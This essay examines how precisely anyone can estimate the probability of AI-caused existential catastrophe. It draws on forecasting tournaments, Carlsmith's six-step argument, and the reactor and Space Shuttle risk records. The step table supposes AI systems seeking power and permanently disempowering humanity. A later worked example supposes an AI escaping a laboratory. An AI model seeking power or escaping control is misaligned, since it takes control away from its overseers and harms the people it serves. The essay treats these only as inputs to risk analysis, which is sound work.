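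It looks practical now to test whether AI forecasters are well calibrated at around 1% on ordinary rare events. Few people would answer 1,700 questions with care, but AI forecasters can answer thousands. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes tournaments in which Metaculus already compares AI systems with its human forecasters. There are some practical difficulties, though none seems prohibitive. The events have to be reasonably independent, and a thousand questions about whether different companies' shares will crash next month would not be, because the answers depend largely on the market as a whole. The question writers won't know the true probabilities, so some of the events will turn out not to be rare. Testing on past events would avoid the wait for outcomes, but a model may have learned those outcomes in training. And if developers replace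 a model every few months, its track record may apply to a system that nobody uses any more.

### From ordinary rare events to extinction

People can be precise about small probabilities on suitable questions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used data from a large tournament on geopolitical questions. Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote it, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. He said the difference between 5% and 2%, for example, can matter for policy.

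A forecaster who puts the chance of a coup at 2% can look up how often coups have happened in similar countries and adjust for recent news. A good record on such questions shows skill at finding a base rate (how often something has happened in similar cases) and judging how far to adjust it. Extinction from AI has no base rate, so even an AI forecaster with perfect calibration on a thousand questions about coups, bank failures and earthquakes would have nothing to apply that skill to. Humanity's survival so far doesn't help much either, because anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction, however large the risk was.

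In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views. But participants forecast near-term events as well as long-term risks, so the organisers could later check whether those who were right about the near term saw the long-term risks differently. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including some on AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

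Superforecasters and specialists were also about equally accurate overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters beat specialists. In this tournament, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On AI, the superforecasters did worse than the specialists. Across four measures of AI progress, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while specialists had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, however, expecting it to be much cheaper by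 2024 than it was.

On average, individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But this improvement was measured on questions whose answers are now known, and it doesn't show that the median forecast for extinction is any closer to the truth.

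The missing correlation rules out simply finding the best short-term forecasters and adopting their p(doom). It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-term risk, because 38 questions may not be enough to identify the skilled forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even 100 questions are too few to pick out the best forecasters reliably, because luck affects the scores so much. If the accuracy scores are mostly noise, they will correlate little with anything. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, which may help, although by then people will have made many of the decisions that the forecasts were supposed to inform.

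A better test would use questions closer to the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead and tracking which kinds of forecaster do best. If a forecaster did well, we would have a reason to trust their view of how fast AI will progress, which is one part of the risk. The paper describes extending these methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

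### Chains of steps

If nobody can test the whole estimate, perhaps forecasters can break it into steps and judge each one separately. In the best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
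| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that would seek power but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. The steps make disagreements easier to locate, because two people can compare their answers to each one. But errors in the steps multiply. If every probability is too high by a factor of 1.3, the correct product is about 1.1%. If every probability is too low by the same factor, the correct product is about 19%, with each probability capped at 100%. Being off by a factor of 1.3, such as estimating 40% when the correct figure is 52%, is not a large error for a judgement of this kind.

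Errors needn't all go the same way. Suppose the correct value of each factor is either 1.3 times higher or 1.3 times lower than Carlsmith's, at random and with the same cap. Of the 64 possible combinations, three-quarters give a product between 2.4% and 8.4%. So even when each judgement is fairly good and the errors partly cancel out, this method can't distinguish a risk of 6% from one of 8%.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that splitting the risk into six steps makes his estimate precise. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He thought of adding a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out, but said that "small differences are in the noise anyway". By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate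 to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the steps.

Using more steps tends to lower the final figure, because people are reluctant to give any one step a probability close to 100%. People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat later ones as less likely than they should. Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem, because people can then overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he was used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement is weak evidence.

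One advantage of splitting an estimate into steps, rather than giving a single figure, is that some steps can be settled over time. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's other numbers but had become certain of the first two steps would now put the risk at 9.9%. Evidence about AI progress can therefore change the estimate for a stated reason. But it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the other four steps, which are mostly about whether AI systems will seek power and whether people will stop them.

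### Means and medians

"Dissolving AI Risk", an entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk, used Carlsmith's steps to argue that most estimates are too high. It asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk for a probability for each step, leaving out the 2070 deadline and considering only AI that escapes human control. A computer then built 5,000 imaginary forecasts by picking one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on. Their geometric mean, the kind of average discussed earlier for the sceptics' and worried forecasters' estimates, was about 1.6%. (Strictly speaking, the essay averaged odds, which makes little difference at such low values.) About half of the imaginary forecasts were below 3%.

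In a chain of multiplied steps, one very low answer does pull down the whole product, and a very high answer elsewhere can't bring it back up. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. The imaginary forecasts therefore bunch at low values, with a few very high ones.

The essay's figure was 1.6%, but the ordinary mean of the same 5,000 imaginary forecasts was close to 15%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is easy to control, in which case the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control, in which case the risk is 50%. The median is 0.1%, which is the risk in the more likely case. The overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. Anyone calculating an expected loss should use the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the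 bad case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules also reward forecasters for stating the mean, even when the median is closer to what people ordinarily call a belief. The 1.6% figure may fairly describe a typical imaginary forecast, but it can't replace a 15% estimate in a decision.

The essay also treats the steps as independent, because it combines answers from different people. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may well also think it will be hard to stop, for related reasons. If one person answers 90% to each of two steps and another answers 10% to each, their own products are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. Mixing can therefore make the mean, which is the figure that matters for decisions, lower than the respondents' own beliefs imply. The geometric mean is 9% either way, so mixing doesn't explain why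 the essay's headline figure is so low. The essay's author acknowledges that correlated steps are a serious weakness of the method.

The spread is still useful to know, because if the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which could help more than refining the average.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Carlsmith's steps and the simulations built on them all assume that the chain describes the danger correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it doesn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

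P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

An estimate normally gives only P(X given A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the second part of the formula adds one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

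Risk estimates can rest on flawed arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that its chance of producing matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, far more than the risk they had calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is poor evidence of safety because nobody could have observed anything else. Their repaired argument still gave a tiny risk.

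Ord and colleagues note that this correction matters most for very low estimates. Among forecasts of AI risk, it therefore affects the sceptics' most. If a sceptic's argument gives a risk of 0.1%, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the corrected estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, which is about six times the original.

Higher estimates change by a smaller factor, but the uncertainty can still make it hard to tell 6% from 8%. Take an argument that gives 7%, again with a 10% chance of being flawed. If the risk when it fails is 1%, the total is 6.4%, and if the risk when it fails is 20%, the total is 8.3%. To choose between those totals, forecasters would need to know how dangerous AI is if they have misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly observe that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so every estimate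 that allows for this is partly a guess. An estimate that leaves it out also relies on a guess, because it assumes the chance is zero.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion would reduce this uncertainty, because the conclusion would be wrong only if all of them failed. When physicists later assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, they argued that such black holes would decay. Black holes from the collider would also have to lose their electric charge to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are not, and the physicists argued that black holes that didn't decay couldn't lose it. Even if both arguments failed, any black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that still exist. Forecasters of AI risk don't have such independent arguments, since most of theirs depend on the same few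 judgements about how capable AI will become and how people will respond.

Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model of a great disaster by its predictions of smaller and more common ones. The LEAP experts have made such a prediction for AI. They give a 62% chance of a far smaller disaster by 2050, and researchers can compare that forecast with what happens. To learn about extinction from the result, researchers would also need to know how the frequency of small AI disasters relates to that of large ones, as they already know for asteroids. A run of fatal accidents might mean that AI is harder to control than people thought, or it might frighten governments into taking precautions that prevent something worse.

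## How precise are risk figures in other branches of engineering?

Nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown when they had almost no accidents to count, and rocket engineers later did the same for the Space Shuttle. Decades of operation have since shown roughly how wrong those estimates were. The size of the errors indicates how precise a risk figure can be when people understand the machine well and can test its parts.

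The first official risk figure for reactors came from the Atomic Energy Commission's poll of experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 study for the US Congress, which estimated that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed. The Commission put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor year (one reactor running for one year). It admitted that nobody would ever know the "exact magnitude", much as Hinton now does about his 10%. Nuclear engineers later replaced the poll with a calculation.

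### From parts to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures leading to it. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor years, and the core then melts unless the emergency cooling works. Analysts trace a failure of the emergency cooling back to the smaller failures that could cause it, and draw these as a fault tree. In this example, the cooling fails if both its pumps fail to start or if their shared power supply fails. Suppose tests show that each pump fails once in 100 starts and the power supply once in 10,000.

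| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The power supply fails | From tests | 0.0001 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 0.0001 + 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| The pipe breaks and cooling fails | 0.001 × 0.0002 | 1 in 5 million per reactor year |

Analysts multiply probabilities where several things must all go wrong, and add them where any one is enough. Adding is slightly inaccurate, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are small. A full assessment repeats this for many starting events, including fires, earthquakes and operators' mistakes, and sums the results.

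The first row assumes that the pumps fail independently. But a single cause can disable both, such as a mechanic fitting the same wrong part to each. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each pump's failures are of this kind, the chance of losing both pumps rises to about 0.0011, and the final figure becomes six times as high, at about 1 in 850,000.

That "tenth" is also the hardest number in the tree to measure. If a pump has failed ten times in 1,000 test starts, its true failure probability is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Only one of those ten failures would have had a shared cause, and with a single case to go on, the highest plausible rate of shared-cause failures is two hundred times the lowest.

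### The reactor record

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full use of the method. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen directed it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, and it took three years and $3 million. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor year, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The NRC's own history says the executive summary presented the study's low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty".

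After critics attacked the calculations, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated its error bands, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much." The study ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made its figure too high. It also handled common-cause failures badly, which probably made the figure too low. The panel doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added almost nothing to the risk. It also pointed out that no fault tree can be complete, because analysts can't prove they have thought of everything.

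The panel nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement that followed this advice (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, but its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs.

Others thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst a little less than four times too low. It agreed that the error bars were too narrow, and estimated that they were too narrow by a factor of 13.

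By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per reactor year, four times the 1975 figure. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American reactors and because Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident, although more than one reactor melted down there. Still, if the 1975 figure had been 12 times too high, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 1 in 25,000.

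The accident record doesn't give a precise frequency either. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000 reactor years, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,080 reactor years, and three or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Three accidents are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any true frequency between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 24,000, a factor of fourteen. Distinguishing two accident frequencies in the ratio of 6 to 8 would take roughly a hundred accidents, just as distinguishing a 6% forecast from an 8% one takes roughly a hundred events, as calculated earlier. With some 400 reactors in the world and one accident per 5,000 reactor years, a hundred accidents would take over a thousand years to occur.

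Most of the study's error seems to have come from accidents missing from its trees. The study hadn't considered that operators might lack instruments to show them what was wrong, as happened at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known kind of accident, and one accident in 15,080 reactor years is close to the prediction. A single event is weak evidence that the rest of the calculation was right, but the pattern fits Ord and colleagues' warning that most of the error in a very low estimate may come from flaws in the argument behind it.

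The NRC now applies the method mainly to a narrower problem, judging plant owners' requests to change a reactor or how it operates. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018) explains that the staff first look at how much the change would increase the frequency of core damage.

| Increase per reactor year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers the request, usually without a figure for the plant's total risk |
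| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Each boundary is ten times the one before, and the NRC describes them as "indicative values only". Estimating a change in risk is often easier than estimating the total. If an owner wants to test a pump less often, analysts calculate the risk before and after the change. Subtracting one from the other cancels errors in the parts of the tree that don't involve the pump, but not errors in the parts that do. The NRC therefore also requires several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, regardless of the calculated risk.

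### The Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that estimates of the risk within NASA differed by a factor of a thousand. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

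NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He preferred the range safety officer's method, which was to count failures in earlier rocket flights. There had been 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

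The managers had no full risk assessment to contradict them. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that NASA stopped doing these assessments during the Moon programme because the estimated risks were so high that they might have alarmed the public.

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts calculated the risk of earlier launches using everything they had learned, including the causes of both fatal accidents. Benjamin and colleagues compared some of those results with estimates made when those launches took place.

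| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| Engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Calculation drawing more on failure data, 1983 | 1 in 35 |
| Partial risk assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Partial risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Retrospective estimate for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

Even the engineers' 1 in 100 was therefore about eight times too low for the early flights. Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* quotes a newspaper report that gives slightly different retrospective figures, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. These figures still come from a model, and a single loss in 25 flights can't confirm them. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row before *Challenger* was only about 12%. The 1995 and 1998 assessments also differ by a factor of 1.8, a larger ratio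 than that between 8% and 6%.

A thorough assessment before the *Challenger* accident would have helped, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk on that flight was still about five times what such an assessment would have predicted. Engineers already knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam falling from the fuel tank could damage the spacecraft. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had survived them. Seal failure destroyed *Challenger*, and foam damage destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and that NASA reduced it substantially only after accidents had exposed the main causes.

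Other new rockets have followed the same pattern. Across 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* explains that risk assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have removed many of the faults. Benjamin and colleagues found that the initial risk from all causes was about 10 times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry. The two risks were about equal for the American Delta, which was based on an existing rocket.

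AI development looks more like the first case, with new technology and strong pressure to move fast. But multiplying someone's p(doom) by five or ten on these grounds would be a mistake. The engineers' ratio corrects a total that covers only the failures analysts have listed. A person who answers "10%" from general judgement may already have allowed for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Bands in engineering standards

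Since errors of this size are normal, engineers often set requirements as bands. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four "safety integrity levels". For a system that has to act only occasionally, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, the level depends on the chance that it fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
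|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Failure probabilities of 5%, 6% and 8% all fall in level 1. A system that failed 15% of the time would not qualify for any level. Someone who sorts AI risk into bands of 1%, 5% and 15% therefore makes finer distinctions than this standard does for a valve controller that engineers can test as often as they like.

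Aviation regulators use even wider bands. In European and American guidance for large aircraft, a "remote" failure happens between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million flight hours, and an "extremely remote" one between once in 10 million and once in a billion. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", or rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators based the billion-hour limit on the accident record, because nobody could test an aircraft for that long. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among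 them, which limited each to one in a billion hours. The hundred was an arbitrary round number, but the rest came from counting accidents. Regulators also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

### When coarse ratings mislead

Many organisations combine frequency bands and severity bands in a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that these ratings can rank hazards worse than chance. This can happen when more severe hazards tend to be rarer, as is often the case in practice.

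A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the effect. Frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as high, and the true risk is the product of the two. The matrix rates a hazard "low" if both scores are low and "medium" if only one is high. If the two scores always add up to 0.75, a hazard scoring 0.4 and 0.35 is rated "low" although its risk is 0.14, while a hazard scoring 0.65 and 0.1 is rated "medium" although its risk is only 0.065.

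The matrix puts every pair of hazards with different ratings in the wrong order, because the "low" hazards all have risks above 0.125 and the "medium" ones all have risks below it. If severity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.75, two hazards picked at random have different ratings four times in nine. In the other five cases the ratings are the same and the user has to guess. The user would therefore pick the larger risk about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

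*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* applies the risk matrix from an American military standard to an example of Cox's. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix gives the second machine the higher rating because each of its leaks is worse, even though the first loses over 52 pounds a week.

Careful design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On a grid, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's minimum requirement that every hazard with the top rating should be riskier than every hazard with the bottom one. A matrix can meet this requirement only if no top-rated cell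 shares an edge with a bottom-rated cell, so it needs at least three ratings. Even then, two hazards with the same rating may have very different risks.

Bands for a single probability don't have this defect. If everyone means the same event, a risk in the 5% band is always larger than one in the 1% band, and the only possible error is that two different risks look equal. The defect returns when people compare different events, such as a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The second is in a higher band, but it has less than a third of the expected deaths.

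### Could AI meet these limits?

Engineers use component tests and accident records to place risks in bands. Someone who places AI catastrophe in a band has neither, and the reactor and Shuttle figures were off by factors of four to eight or more even though they were based on far better evidence. An AI estimate could be more accurate by luck, but nothing in the engineering record suggests that anyone could know it was.

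The accepted limits are also far below any of the AI bands. The NRC looks for a total below 1 in 10,000 per reactor year for core damage, and below 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Spread evenly over ten years, a 1% chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the limit for a large early release. A 15% chance over the same period is about 1,600 times that limit.

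This comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because the nuclear limits apply to one reactor and p(doom) applies to the whole world. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release every year, the chance of at least one such release in a decade would be about 4%, so regulators might already tolerate a probability close to the 5% band. But the worst accident in the 1957 study would kill 3,400 people, and extinction would kill over eight billion, more than two million times as many. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, 4% per decade for the nuclear accident would become about 1 in 60 million per decade for extinction. The sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2023 gave a median of 0.1% by 2100, which is still thousands of times higher per decade.

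One can object that regulators set these limits for technologies that have alternatives and whose benefits differ from those of AI. A country that refuses a reactor can burn gas or build wind turbines, and a passenger who distrusts aircraft can often take a train. Advanced AI might cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes, and there may be no other way to do the same. People accept larger risks for larger benefits. NASA kept flying astronauts after its own assessments put the chance of losing them at around 1 in 100.

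The objection is a good reason not to copy a nuclear limit into a rule for AI, but it doesn't show that a risk of 1% or 5% would be acceptable. That would depend on how large the benefits are, who receives them and whether a slower or safer route could provide most of them. The astronauts also chose to fly, while most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have had no say. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the US government assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity, so that people could compare them with the risks of reactors. For AI, the equivalent would be to estimate the risk of developing it more slowly, or with stronger safeguards, as carefully as the risk of continuing as now.

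## What is the case for coarse bands such as 1%, 5% and 15%?

If an engineering standard places a valve controller only within a factor of ten, people who estimate the risk from AI could reasonably choose from a short list of bands too. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed 1%, 5% and 15% in particular, so these values are best treated as an example. The argument for such a list goes like this:

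1. The evidence can't separate nearby probabilities such as 6% and 8%.
2. Most decisions would be the same at either figure.
3. A finer figure suggests knowledge that nobody has.
4. So people should state only the band.

Forecasting tournaments, chains of steps and the reactor record all support the claim about evidence, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that claim alone. A kitchen scale that is often off by 20 grams can't reliably separate 310 grams from 320, yet a cook who reads 320 would still do better to assume 320 than 300. Anyone who rounds needs a further reason, either that the lost digits wouldn't affect a decision or that keeping them would mislead people.

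### How far apart the bands are

One way to judge the size of a band is by how much evidence it takes to move someone out of it. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying the old odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 1% to 5% therefore takes evidence that is 99/19, or about 5.2, times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 5% to 15% takes evidence that is about 3.4 times likelier.

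Suppose someone thinks that if an AI catastrophe is coming, there is a 50% chance that an AI system will escape from a laboratory first, and that if no catastrophe is coming, the chance of an escape is 10%. An escape would then raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to about 5%. To go from 6% to 8%, they would need evidence with, say, a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and about a 37% chance if it isn't. Few people could defend a distinction that small, and almost any piece of AI news might shift the estimate that much in either direction.

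The natural edges of the bands are halfway between their values in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), because equally strong pieces of evidence move a person equal distances on that scale. This puts the edges at about 2.25% and 8.8%, so 6% and 8% belong to the 5% band, and Hinton's 10% belongs to the 15% band. Ordinary midpoints would put the edges at 3% and 10%, which can change an estimate's band. Liam Robins's estimate in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) belongs to the 5% band with the first pair of edges and to the 1% band with the second. Robins says he isn't confident that he reached the right answer.

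Bands of 1%, 5% and 15% don't cover all the published estimates. Irving's 50% is far above the highest band, and the sceptics' 0.1% is far below the lowest. A list that starts at 1% might also push answers up, since someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to choose 1%. The list would need at least one band below 1% and another well above 15%.

The log score gives a measure of what rounding loses. If the best available estimate is 8% and someone states 5%, their expected score is worse by

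0.08 × ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.008.

Losses are measured in nats, or natural units of information. A forecaster who loses one nat gave the actual outcome a probability about 2.7 times too low. A loss of 0.008 nats means the probability was about 0.8% too low, on average. The last column of the table shows how many unrelated such questions the 8% forecast would need to have a 95% chance of getting the better total score.

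| Best estimate | Stated as | Expected loss in nats | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% | 0.003 | 1,800 |
| 8% | 5% | 0.008 | 770 |
| 8% | 15% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 8% | 1% | 0.1 | 90 |

Reporting an 8% estimate as 1% loses about twelve times as much information, measured by the log score, as reporting it as 5%. This favours bands roughly as coarse as 1%, 5% and 15%, because choosing the wrong band loses far more information than rounding within the right one. But the log score measures only accuracy, and a small loss of accuracy can have a large effect on spending. A budget set in proportion to the risk would be 60% larger at 8% than at 5%.

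### Whether a finer figure would change anything

The pseudonymous writer harsimony argues in *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* that a single threshold is enough. Harsimony thinks AI plausibly has a more than 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each have a lower chance. If so, AI is already the most important existential risk, and a more precise estimate between 1% and 99% wouldn't change priorities much. It also wouldn't much change which safety projects deserve money, since people should try as many as possible, quickly.

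Many forecasters would deny that the risk is above 1%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 0.38%. But the same group's median for extinction from any cause was 1%, so AI may be the largest risk by their estimates too. That ranking depends on how AI compares with other dangers, not on whether its risk exceeds 1%. A commenter added that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on, because the best choice also depends on how much the money can reduce each risk.

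Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on setting priorities, replied that his experience was the opposite. He would rather have "robust broadly credible values" for the risk than billions of dollars to reduce it. Such values would help set budgets and could even reverse the direction of a policy. A government has a reason to race if it fears that a rival will build advanced AI first and misuse it, but a reason to slow down if it fears losing control of its own AI. Which policy is better depends partly on which danger is greater, and so does how long a company should delay a release for testing.

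Harsimony answered that even a 1% chance of extinction should make everyone very cautious, and that how far people can change the risk matters more. Harsimony wrote that cutting the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. This is wrong for the first cut, which raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, an increase of only a tenth, while the second raises it tenfold, from 1% to 10%. But both cuts add nine percentage points, so they have the same benefit, which is enough for harsimony's argument.

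The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes a similar argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular view of the risk, but he thinks mathematicians should reduce it by 0.1 percentage points if they can, since that would save over eight million lives in expectation. We can use this argument without knowing the level of risk if we know the reduction in percentage points. If we know only that a project would remove a tenth of the risk, the level matters, because the project would remove 0.5 points from a 5% risk and 1.5 points from a 15% risk.

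Shulman seems right about budgets, but the figure he would pay for is one that people have good reason to believe. His argument shows that better evidence would be valuable, not that anyone should state more digits with the evidence they have now.

Harsimony later agreed with a commenter who said that precision finer than a factor of ten probably doesn't matter. That claim is weaker than the original, since it treats 1% and 10% as different. It also supports coarser bands than 1%, 5% and 15%, whose adjacent values are only three to five times apart.

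A later forum post, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, asks for examples of actions that depend on the figure. It gives a made-up rule to illustrate what would help: race to build advanced AI if the risk is below 2%, don't race if it is above 10%, and keep racing as a last resort in between. Shulman's reply contains no such rule. The post also notes that Carlsmith's main conclusion, that the risk was disturbingly large, would have been true at both his original estimate of 5% and his revised estimate of more than 10%. That revision moved him from the 5% band to the 15% band, so even these bands may be finer than his conclusion needed.

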